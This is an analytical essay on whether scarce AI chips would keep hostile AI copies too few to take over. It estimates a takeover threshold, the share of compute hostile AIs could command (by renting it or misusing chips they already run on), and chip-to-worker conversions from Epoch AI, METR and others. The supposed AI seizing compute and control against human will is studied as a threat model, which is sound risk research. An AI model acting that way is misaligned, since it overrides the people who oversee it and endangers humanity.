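# How many AI copies would amount to a credible takeover threat

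## Why an argument from scarce compute needs a number of copies

An AI system able to do most of what a human professional does at a desk would run on specialised computer chips, which are in limited supply. Some people who write about the risks of AI argue that, because of this, too few copies could run at once to overpower humanity in the first years after such a system arrives. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues more generally that AI will soon run into limits, including limits on computing power, and that these lower the risk and give people more time to adapt.

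The argument that scarce compute would leave too few AI copies for a takeover depends on how many copies would be enough, which its supporters rarely state. We can't get that number from a count of the AIs that the world's chips could run.

### Terms

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers. To use it, a company loads the file onto chips and starts a session. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model. An agent is a copy with tools, such as a web browser, and a task that it pursues over many steps. Copies of one model have the same abilities and can work on different problems at the same time. A new human worker takes decades to raise and train, but a company can duplicate a finished AI onto as many computers as it has. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, discusses this contrast.

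Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Engineers count the arithmetic needed to produce each token in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip, and measure the rate in FLOP/s, operations per second. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model rather than train it. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, defines the unit by processing performance, which he considers most relevant to training and still a strong proxy for inference.

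A human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one full-time human worker on tasks the AI can do. One copy of an AI may amount to several human-equivalents if it works quickly and around the clock, or to less than one if it needs constant correction.

Takeover here means that AIs gain lasting control over humanity's future against human will. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* uses nearly the same definition, in which the AI has sole control over the future of the world. Killing everyone would be one way to reach that state, but the definition does not require it. It also does not require AIs to be able to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running without people. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* treats such self-sufficiency as a separate milestone, probably a late one, and as a precondition for full human extinction. AIs that controlled a living human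 workforce would not need to be self-sufficient, so the number of AIs needed for takeover may be well below the number needed to replace humanity.

### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Running one human-level AI takes many chips.
2. The world has a limited stock of chips, which grows only as fast as factories can produce them.
3. Therefore only a small number of human-level AIs could run at the same time.
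4. Therefore an attempt by those AIs to take over would fail.

The first three steps amount to a division. If the world has C chips and each human-equivalent occupies c of them, the supply of human-equivalents is S = C / c. The fourth step does not follow from any value of S alone. It needs a threshold population, N\*, the number of human-equivalents at which a hostile set of AIs could credibly attempt a takeover. It also needs some account of how much of the supply would be hostile, because most chips at any moment will be doing ordinary work for their owners. Write f for the fraction of the supply that hostile AIs could direct to their own ends. Scarcity then protects humanity only while

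f × S < N\*

Suppose the world's chips could run a million human-equivalent AIs, and hostile AIs could command a tenth of those chips, enough to run 100,000 copies. That is a tenth of what they would need if takeover required a million copies, but ten times what they would need if it required 10,000, in which case the scarcity of chips would offer no protection.

Anyone who argues that scarce compute keeps us safe has to show that N\* is at least some large figure and that f × S is at most some smaller one. Establishing danger requires an upper limit on N\* and a lower limit on f × S that is higher still. An example of a population that would surely be enough gives only an upper limit on N\*, so it can't supply the lower limit that the argument from scarcity needs.

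Discussions of this question often confuse three quantities: how many copies could run, how many of them hostile AIs could command, and how many would be enough for a takeover. Chip statistics help estimate the first. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs. AIs that captured all the compute at one of those companies would therefore still hold only part of the world's total.

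In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell argued against the idea that an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power within days. He estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips at the time and guessed that about 10% of that capacity was available to rent. Renting all the flagship chips, by his estimate, would cost over $1 million an hour. His 10% is an early figure for the commanded fraction, f, at least for an AI that pays for its compute, although he was trying to bound how quickly an AI could retrain itself and was not counting copies. An AI that misused the chips it was already running on would face a different limit.

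How many copies would be enough depends on what the AIs can do, who opposes them and how alert the opposition is, not on any statistic about chips.

### From the price of a copy to the number of copies

The claim that running costs limit the impact of large models began as a point about economics and was only later used in arguments about takeover. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a forum post from around 2021, challenged the common assumption that training is expensive and running is cheap, so that a developer who has trained a human-level model can immediately deploy a practically unlimited number of copies. At the time, generating 750 words with OpenAI's GPT-3 cost 6 cents. At a proportional price, the same text from a model a thousand times larger would cost $60, about as much as a good human writer charges, and an AI that expensive would hardly transform the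 economy overnight.

The post added a physical constraint, which was that running billions of copies would take a great many supercomputers that did not exist. As a rule of thumb, its author expected a transformative impact only once the copies outnumbered humanity, at about 8 billion. Such explicit thresholds are unusual, but this one is for economic transformation, which means replacing or outproducing most human labour. Seizing control could take far fewer copies, so 8 billion cannot be used as N\*.

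Some of the hardware figures were also too pessimistic. According to the post, GPT-3 needed hundreds of chips just to hold the model in memory. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Replies to the post attacked the cost estimate from two sides. One commenter pointed out that developers can shrink a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. The author doubted that this would help enough, since in one published case a fivefold reduction in size had lost most of the advantage of the bigger model. Another commenter compared OpenAI's price with the rent on the underlying hardware. A machine performing 100 trillion operations per second cost well under $1 an hour, and a model that matched trained humans while using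 that much computing power would be transformative. A third worked out that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 250. (The working leaves out that a reader at 250 words a minute gets through four words a second; with that included the gap is nearer 60, still large.)

The author conceded that the lower cost was probably more realistic, and argued more narrowly that the shortage of machines would be a bottleneck if human-level AI came within about ten years, but might not be on longer timelines. The commenter who had brought up the rental price largely agreed about the shortage, but expected it to be brief. Shortage is a stronger argument than price, because a high price per copy deters a customer who compares it with a salary but matters less to an AI using chips that somebody else has paid for, while a shortage of chips limits both.

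A version of the claim based on cost still appears in newer work on reasoning models, which use more inference compute on each task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that developers can increase compute per task only until the AI becomes too expensive to be useful. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this cost burden will persist, while Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast.

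### The calculation with 80 chips per human

By 2023 some writers had begun to measure computing power in people. *A Person of Compute* (geohot, 2023) defined one person of compute as 20 quadrillion FLOP/s, which took 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and about 30 kilowatts of power. By that measure, the 2,048 A100s Meta used to train its LLaMA model came to 32 people.

A forum comment about Nvidia's 2024 output then put the scarcity argument into figures. It assumed that matching the computing power of one human takes 80 H100s. Holding the model in memory would take 800, but operators can batch, which means that many copies share one stored model and the chips process their requests together. On these assumptions 800 chips would serve about ten human-equivalents, and 80 is the right divisor so long as copies run in groups. Nvidia was producing about 2 million H100s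 a year, so:

2,000,000 / 80 = 25,000 person-equivalents a year

If a mind slightly better than humans at every task needs ten times the hardware, the same chips can run 2,500 of them. The commenter then supposed that a strategic superintelligence, which humans would have trouble containing, would need 10,000 times the minimum, and arrived at 200 copies. But that figure assumes 10,000 chips per mind. At 10,000 times the 80-chip minimum, the chips could run only two or three. The commenter claimed no confidence in the numbers and offered them to show that computing power becomes the limiting factor.

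The calculation is useful because its assumptions are visible, but two of them need checking before anyone relies on the result. First, 25,000 is an annual addition. Chips last for several years, so the population that could run at any time is the sum of several years' output, and output has been growing. Second, the figure of 80 chips is very uncertain. Cannell credited a high-end chip with about a quadrillion FLOP/s, which would reduce the number of chips needed for geohot's person to 20. caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, started from the price of AI work and estimated that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, which is 1/160 of the hardware that the 80-chip figure implies. That estimate covers only tasks that current models already solve, so it leaves out the work that would presumably be hardest to automate. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*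 (2023) goes further, and if its view is right, the first step of the scarcity argument is false. It gives 75% odds that a single high-end retail graphics card could run an AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, after some years of work on the algorithm's efficiency.

Two million H100s would amount to 25,000 human-equivalents at 80 chips per human, or 4 million at half a chip. But even a precise value for the supply would not settle the fourth step, because the comment gave no figure for how many human-equivalents would be dangerous.

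### Who has stated a threshold

Very few authors say how many copies a takeover would require, and those who come closest have mostly offered illustrations. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that humanity would have a civilisation-level problem if something with human-like skills sought to disempower it and had a population similar to humanity's or larger. He meant this as a sufficient condition, so it puts N\* at no more than several billion but leaves open whether a thousandth of that would be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions AIs smart enough to take over "if they had a million instances", but uses the million only as an example.

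*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* raises the opposite doubt. It considers a world with hundreds of millions of AIs doing research and questions whether even that many would be enough for a takeover, because the scenario leaves out competition between states and the general messiness of events. If that is right, N\* has no single value but depends on the political situation in which the AIs act.

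A comment under *How dangerous is human-level AI?* comes closer to deriving a number. The commenter imagined that taking over the world means passing a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping whoever attempts it. A single human-level AI would almost certainly fail, but out of a thousand maybe one would succeed. Taken literally, these figures give each AI a 0.99^1000 chance of success, or about 1 in 23,000. A thousand independent attempts then have a 4% chance of producing at least one success, and even odds require about 16,000. The threshold therefore depends on how likely success must be for an attempt to count as credible, and raising that probability from 4% to 50% multiplies the number of AIs needed by sixteen. But the attempts probably would not be independent. Copies of one model would tend to fail at the same obstacles, which lowers the odds, but they could also pool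 their efforts, which may raise the odds a great deal. A later commenter in the thread suggested that a perfectly loyal group of copies would avoid the internal conflicts of human organisations, but did not know how many humans such a group would match.

Participants in other forum exchanges simply guessed. One thought 5,000 brains' worth of hardware would be enough for a takeover, because Hitler and Stalin had one brain each. Both men commanded millions of other people, so the example is better evidence of the value of position and allies than of the headcount needed. Another participant assumed that a superintelligence able to kill humanity would need the power of 10 billion human brains, but allowed that taking over would probably need less. A third replied that 10 million simulated humans would likely be enough. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) does derive a critical population, but for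 the point at which a group of misaligned agents starts to grow instead of shrinking, rather than for a takeover.

The guesses span a factor of two million, and whether compute is too scarce for a takeover depends on which one is used. If the AIs commanded all 25,000 human-equivalents from a year of chip production, an assumption generous to them, they would have five times as many as a threshold of 5,000 requires, but would fall short of a threshold of 10 million by a factor of 400.

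## Converting tokens and chips into human-equivalents

Estimates of the hardware that matches one human range from half an H100 to 80 H100s. Much of the gap comes from whether the estimate measures a human's work in brain operations, words of thought, or hours of finished work. Any error in c, the number of chips per human-equivalent, throws off the supply, S, by the same factor.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla applied several conversions to one company's chips in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, 2025), so we can compare the results directly. They estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, about 480,000, for inference. They call human-equivalents "digital workers". Having several million digital workers does not mean that OpenAI could fill several million jobs, because current models cannot do everything those jobs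 involve.

### Brain computation

One conversion treats the brain as a computer and divides:

human-equivalents = FLOP/s the chips deliver / FLOP/s of one brain

Chips deliver much less than their rated speed when they run language models, partly because they spend time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips reach between 5% and 30% of their peak, and put the fleet's output at around 10^25 FLOP a day. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s gets through 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, so the fleet comes to

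10^25 / (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 116,000

or roughly 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is only 70. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million. Since Denain and colleagues have "tens of millions" of workers in their subtitle, the factor may come from an earlier draft.

The weak point of the method is the estimate of the brain's computing power. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2016) asked how many human-equivalent minds an AI could run if it took over all the world's computers and was as efficient as a brain. She put the world's hardware at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s or somewhat more, and reported brain estimates from about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. At the median estimate, the hardware would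 add only a hundred to a thousand minds, about as many as a large technology company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. At the lowest estimate, it would add tens of millions, still under 1% of humanity.

The same range gives even stranger results for OpenAI's fleet. The 480,000 chips amount to 3.9 million people with the lowest brain estimate, 116 people with the median, and about a hundred-thousandth of a person with the highest. Epoch AI's estimate of 10^15 is a thousandth of Grace's median. The forum calculation with 80 H100s per human implies about 8 × 10^16, if each chip performs a quadrillion operations per second. The choice of published brain estimate can therefore make scarcity look either severe or trivial.

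A better measurement of the brain would not settle the matter either, because a particular AI program may need a different amount of computation than evolution did. Grace's case for using the brain at all was modest. Brains produce intelligent behaviour, so their efficiency is within the possible range, and one data point is better than none. She thought the comparison fitted brain emulations, which would reproduce a brain in software, better than other kinds of AI, a group that includes language models.

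### Thinking speed

Instead of comparing machinery, we can compare output. A language model produces tokens, and a person who reads, writes and thinks can be said to get through tokens too. The conversion is then

human-equivalents = tokens the AIs produce per day / tokens one worker gets through per day

Epoch AI estimated the top of this fraction, the number of tokens produced per day, in two ways, one based on chips and the other on usage. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, meaning each one used in the calculation. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, its main model in 2025, but Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by that gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times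 as many as a year before, which suggests about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and business customers using OpenAI's programming interface might add another 4 trillion. Epoch AI mixed the distributions from the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

For the human side it took a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, so

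19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This is nearly 700 times the result from brain computation, for the same chips on the same day. A factor of 3 arises because the brain calculation assumes a brain running all day, while the token calculation assumes an eight-hour workday. The remaining factor of about 230 arises because generating a token takes little computation. On Epoch AI's figures, a GPT-5 session producing text at the pace of human thought, between eight and nine tokens a second, would need around 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, compared with the 10^15 assumed for a brain.

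The 80 million figure depends on the assumption that a token from GPT-5 does as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI did not accept that assumption as it stands. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would use to do the same translation, for instance, but many more on software tasks.

Token statistics also include a lot of rereading. An agent's model reads the whole history again at each step of a task. Operators keep the intermediate results of earlier reading in a cache, and reusing them takes far less computation than reading the text for the first time. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, while people used 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. If the 7.3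 trillion is a daily average, naively dividing it by 240,000 tokens per worker per day gives 30 million workers, and excluding the cached tokens lowers that to under 5 million.

Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion largely avoids this problem because it is an estimate of the tokens that GPT-5 generates. Epoch AI cross-checked it against Google's models, which reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day. But Google's total may include many tokens that the models only read.

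### Task cost

Human-equivalents should be measured by finished work, so a third conversion counts the tokens used to produce it. The research organisation METR times skilled people on software tasks, such as debugging a program, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of human work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day are enough for 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers.

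GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person, who thinks at a rate of 30,000 tokens per hour. Some of the extra tokens presumably go to false starts, checking, and spelling out things that an experienced programmer sees at a glance.

This is the most direct of the conversions, since it measures work that both people and AIs have done. Its weakness is that it covers only one kind of work. METR (2026) explains that calibrating agents against human effort is attractive because, if an agent's equivalent in human time were stable across tasks, we could predict its performance on a new task without testing it. The translation example suggests that this equivalent is not very stable. An exchange rate from debugging may be badly wrong for negotiation, laboratory planning or running an organisation, which may matter more than debugging in a takeover attempt.

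Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and task-cost approaches into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This median is lower than the inputs in its article imply. The task-cost range has a midpoint of about 7.6 million on a logarithmic scale, and thinking speed gives 80 million, so weighting the two equally would put the centre near 25 million. Epoch AI's code must either give task cost much more weight or use input ranges that extend lower than the article's round numbers suggest.

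Dividing the 480,000 chips by each result gives the quantity c that the argument from scarcity needs.

| What counts as one human | Human-equivalents on OpenAI's 2025 inference chips | H100-equivalents per human-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A brain at 10^18 FLOP/s (Grace's median) | 116 | 4,100 |
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s (Epoch AI's figure) | 116,000 | 4 |
| A brain at 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s (Grace's lowest) | 3.9 million | 0.12 |
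| 0.8 to 8 million tokens of software work a day | 2.4 to 24 million | 0.2 to 0.02 |
| 240,000 tokens of thought a day | 80 million | 0.006 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 7 million | 0.07 |

Two million H100s are equivalent to 25,000 people at 80 chips per person, about 480,000 at four chips per person, and about 29 million at Epoch AI's combined median.

The 90% interval alone spans a factor of 750 and includes 10 million, one of the guesses people have made at a takeover threshold. So even if that guess were right and we knew OpenAI's chip count, we could not say whether its chips were enough to run that many digital workers in 2025. The conversion hardly matters for a guess of 5,000, because every row of the table except the first exceeds it.

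### Token rates and costs in 2026

Newer figures more often describe agents' token speed or cost than how much human work they complete. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, defines a digital employee as an agent that produces 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. That comes to 360,000 tokens an hour, twelve times the human thinking rate and within the range for METR's tasks. At leading models' prices of $15 to $25 per million output tokens, such an agent costs $864 to $1,440 a month, or about $5 to $9 an hour. In 2025, Epoch AI put GPT-5's cost at $1 to $10 for a task that takes a software engineer an hour, for which the engineer might earn $50 to $100.

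The two sets of prices agree, but only Epoch AI's prices are for completed work. 01.me assumes 100 tokens a second amounts to one employee. By the METR rates, an agent running at that speed would do between 0.36 and 3.6 hours of human software work per hour.

Prices are also an unreliable guide to hardware. 01.me estimates that chips, power and facilities account for about $125 of a $2,950 monthly price, after the cloud provider, the model's developer and the company selling the finished product have each added a margin. Conversions that infer hardware from prices, such as caseymilkweed's estimate of half a chip per human, will therefore tend to overstate the hardware each worker needs.

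01.me's hardware estimate also comes to about half a chip per digital employee. In that estimate, a machine with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and half that in ordinary service, enough for 15 digital employees. 01.me's worldwide total is 6.8 million digital employees. This is close to Epoch AI's 7 million only by coincidence, because Epoch AI's figure covers a single company's chips.

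Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers supervise 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour day of their own, and spend up to $2.5 million a year on inference. If an agent-workday means eight hours of running time, that is about 25 hours of agent time per working day, or roughly one agent running around the clock. This measures how long the agents ran, and the amount of human work they replaced could be much smaller or larger. At $5 to $9 an hour, $2.5 million would keep between 30 and 60 agents running all year, far more than the average implies, so the heaviest users must be far from typical or their agents must cost much more per hour than 01.me's. These figures will date quickly, because Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding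 agents was doubling roughly every month.

The number of agents each chip can run has also been changing, and counting FLOP captures only part of the change. An agent with a long history needs a lot of memory for its cache, and the chip has to read that cache to produce each token. Memory size, memory speed and the links between chips can therefore limit the number of agents before arithmetic does. Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index to account for these limits. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the capacity of the world's chips for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

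The index assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens in each request. On that workload, an Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), although its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. But in a check with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300's throughput was only about half the modelled figure. A 2025 estimate of chips per human-equivalent based on H100s and FLOP will therefore be too high for newer chips, by an amount that depends on how many tokens the agents have in their cache.

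### Working hours

Many estimates count copies, not tokens, and a copy can work nights and weekends. There are 168 hours in a week, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that runs without a break puts in the hours of

168 / 40 = 4.2

employees. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use this ratio to turn a projected population of nonstop agents into the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. They point out that the comparison covers hours alone and leaves aside how fast the agents work and how well.

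The factor of 4.2 applies to some calculations, but not to Epoch AI's token calculation, which already contains a factor of 3 because it divides everything the chips produce in 24 hours by what a person does in eight. Multiplying by the full 4.2 would count the nights twice. Only weekends still need to be added, and seven million workers' worth of output on each of seven days equals the output of 9.8 million people with a five-day week.

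The brain-based calculation doesn't adjust for working hours. Converting its estimate to the 40-hour week that Epoch AI uses raises it from 116,000 to about 490,000. Epoch AI's estimate is then 20 times the brain-based one, instead of 70 times.

01.me's estimate of 6.8 million digital employees also leaves out working hours, though less obviously. The employees work 40 hours a week, but the calculation reserves hardware for all of them all week. That makes sense for a company whose agents must all be available during office hours. If the agents took turns, the same hardware could run up to 4.2 times as many, or about 28 million.

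All of this assumes that the agents always have something useful to do. An agent waiting for a signature or a delivery will gain little from being able to work through the weekend.

### Speed

Copies can also run faster than people think, and then a headcount says very little until we know the speed. Dean wrote his *Compute Forecast* in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AIs take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. By the end of 2027, he expected, a leading company could run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. Multiplying copies by speed gives 50 million human-equivalents at any moment, and allowing for hours gives

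1,000,000 × 50 × 4.2 = 210 million

The result depends on the human speed we assume. Dean's 50 times corresponds to 500 words a second, which implies a human speed of 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. At the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI uses, the same copies would be 79 times faster than a person and amount to about 330 million workers. We can instead base the conversion on the tokens needed per task. 500 words a second is about 2.4 million tokens an hour, enough at GPT-5's rates to complete between 2.4 and 24 hours of human software work, so the million copies would amount to between 10 million and 100 million workers. GPT-5's rates may not fit a superintelligent model, which could need far fewer tokens for the same task.

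The body of the forecast gives lower figures for the end of 2027, with 600,000 copies each running at 430 tokens a second. Those copies would produce about 40% as many tokens as a million copies at 500 words a second.

An operator can trade the number of copies against their speed, within limits. Dean calculated this for 1,000 hypothetical inference chips of 2027, each of which has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes a second. The model takes up 5 terabytes. To run as many copies as possible, the operator puts the whole model on every chip and fills 11 terabytes with the caches of 440 copies. For each new token, the chip reads the model and the caches, 16 terabytes in all, so each copy generates 720 / 16 = 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies.

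To run copies as fast as possible, the operator spreads each model over ten chips and lets it serve only ten copies, which reduces the total to 1,000 copies. The ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second and need about 5.3 terabytes per token, which gives roughly 1,350 tokens a second.

The first arrangement has 440 times as many copies as the second and produces 15 times as many tokens in total. By Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, the first amounts to 2.3 million people thinking at once and the second to 160,000. The smaller group might still be more capable on a problem whose steps must be done in order, because each of its copies gets through a week of human thought in about an hour. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that on harder problems the gains from adding agents in parallel diminish very quickly.

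Dean's 440,000 copies have an average history of 20,000 tokens. With the 262,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumes in its index, each cache would be 13 times larger and a chip would hold about 33 copies instead of 440, unless the model stored its history more compactly. The same chips could therefore run far fewer agents on long projects than on short tasks.

Fast thinking also helps less when an agent has to wait for something outside the computer. Suppose a fraction w of a human's time on a task goes to waiting, for a colleague's reply or a slow program, and the AI thinks s times faster but waits just as long. The whole task then speeds up by

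1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

With s = 50 and no waiting, the AI is 50 times faster. With a tenth of the time spent waiting, it is 8.5 times faster, and with half, just under twice as fast. The chips can run other copies during the wait, so waiting reduces the fleet's total output less than it slows any one project.

Some tasks slow agents down even when there is no waiting involved. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time and people 72.4%, according to 01.me, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and their later steps could take three times as long as the early ones. 01.me estimates that a digital employee is no faster than a person at such work and 10 to 100 times as productive at writing code and documents, but gives no measurement for the second figure. If that range is right, 6.8 million digital employees equal 68 million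 to 680 million people at writing code and documents, and at most 6.8 million at using desktop software.

### Failed attempts

Failed attempts reduce the number of human workers a fleet of agents is equivalent to. If each attempt uses T tokens and succeeds with probability p, attempts are independent, and identifying the successes takes no extra compute, then each success takes T / p tokens on average. An agent that uses 300,000 tokens on an hour-long task and succeeds half the time therefore needs 600,000 tokens per hour of finished work, so the fleet is equivalent to half as many workers as one that never fails. Epoch AI's article includes no separate term for failures.

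The assumptions behind T / p favor the AI. Copies of one model tend to share their failures, so another attempt may use more tokens and fail again. Checking a program takes little effort if tests can show whether it works, but an expert may need as long to check a plan or a piece of advice as to write it. If people have to do the checking, the number of people limits the output however many copies there are.

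Errors also build up when each step relies on the one before. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a twenty-step task succeeds 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore multiply the number of useful workers on long projects while barely changing it on short ones. People make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the error rate of a human team that has the same chance to notice and fix its mistakes.

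More spending can buy some reliability, for example through longer reasoning or several tries. METR represents this by writing an agent's score as a function of the amount spent, s_A(x), and valuing the agent at whatever spending gives the best combination of the two:

max over x ≥ 0 of U(s_A(x), x)

Here U is the benefit to the user, which rises with the score and falls with the expense. A model therefore has no single price per human-hour. Easy tasks require little spending, but near the limit of the model's ability, each further improvement costs more than the last. An estimate based on tasks the model does easily will therefore overstate the number of human-equivalent workers for tasks it can barely do. This matters because most people would expect a takeover attempt to involve hard tasks and opponents trying to make them harder.

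### Work outside the AI's abilities

Multiplying a headcount by the right factors can account for hours, speed and failures, but not for tasks that an AI cannot do at all. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that current AIs cannot do with any amount of inference compute.

If AIs can do a share *a* of the work in a project and people must do the rest, the people can finish at most 1 / (1 − *a*) times as much as before, even if the AIs' part takes no time. If *a* is 90%, the limit is ten times as much. A company with 1,000 employees could then rent 7 million digital workers and still get no more done than 10,000 employees would without AI. To exceed that limit, it would have to hire more people or wait for AIs that could do more of the work.

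Tests on real jobs suggest that the missing share still mattered in late 2026. Epoch AI gave models open-ended tasks from its own research work and had the results graded by its own standards. In October it reported that the leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a further test in November, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability. One organisation's research tasks are a narrow sample, but they are closer to a whole job than METR's self-contained software tasks.

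For a hostile group of AIs, the limit depends on which tasks a takeover would require and whether the AIs could get people to do the ones they couldn't. A million copies that write excellent software but cannot keep a long plan on track are a million human-equivalents for software and perhaps none for planning. The scarcity argument assumes human-level AIs, which would have the missing skills. But the token rates in these conversions come from models that lack those skills, and nobody has measured how many tokens an hour of competent planning takes, because no model yet plans well enough to test.

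Epoch AI also expects future AIs to perform some tasks that no human could, and a count of human workers cannot measure the value of that work.

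## How many copies could be run, and how many hostile AIs could command

Even if we agree on how to convert chips to people, the supply S depends on which chips we count. Some estimates include only the chips that trained the model, others include all the chips one company uses, and others include every AI chip in the world.

### The chips that trained the model

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough chips to run many copies at once. This surplus is sometimes called a compute overhang. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used this reasoning to estimate how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run. *Counting AGIs*, a project from BlueDot Impact's AI safety course, goes through his steps and extends the method to future models. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence,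 here means a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can.

Davidson put GPT-4's training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which means that the chips delivered

(3 × 10^25) / (115 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

He estimated that the model had about 500 billion parameters, so each token would take about 10^12 FLOP and the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. That would be enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. He expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, assuming each model would have ten times the parameters of the last and train on ten times as much text.

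It may seem odd that the number of copies rises when each copy costs more to run. The reason is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text the model learns from, and running the model takes about 2 for each token it produces. In the time the chips needed to train on one token, they can therefore produce about three, whatever the model's size. If the model trained on D tokens over T seconds, and each copy produces r tokens a second, then

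copies = 3D / (T × r)

Davidson's assumptions imply that GPT-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text, which again gives 300,000 copies. The number of copies is proportional to the amount of training text. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a bigger model needs more chips to run but also more chips to train in the same time.

A 2024 estimate of the compute overhang found that 1.6 million copies of a 70-billion-parameter model could run at once. If each copy produces ten tokens a second, together they need about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, somewhat less than Davidson's figure for GPT-4's chips. The number of copies is still five times Davidson's because the model is about a seventh of the size. But a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 was well below human level, so 1.6 million copies were not equivalent to 1.6 million people.

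*Counting AGIs* applies the method to 2030. It takes 2 × 10^29 FLOP as the largest training run possible before then, from an analysis by Epoch AI, and assumes that the run lasts 100 days. The chips would then deliver 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. To get from there to a population, the post tries several assumptions about what an AGI would cost to run. If we set one human at ten words a second, the fastest of the post's benchmarks, they give:

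| Assumption about running costs | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Compute per token rises in proportion to training compute, at GPT-3's ratio | 8,000 |
| One AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, like a brain | 23 million |
| An H100 runs the model at a hundredth of GPT-4's speed, and the developer has 102 million H100-equivalents | 20 million |
| Each token costs the same as GPT-4's | 6 billion |

Benchmarking on typing speed, 52 words a minute, would give more than eleven times as many copies wherever the calculation uses words.

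Both extremes rest on weak assumptions. GPT-3's training took about 900 billion times as much computation as producing one token. By the formula above, that ratio is three times the number of training tokens, which was about 300 billion for GPT-3. Holding the ratio fixed therefore means assuming that an AGI of 2030 learns from no more text than GPT-3 did. GPT-4's ratio was already much higher, at about 6 trillion to 1 on the post's own inputs (the post prints 60 billion). The post calls this its least appealing method.

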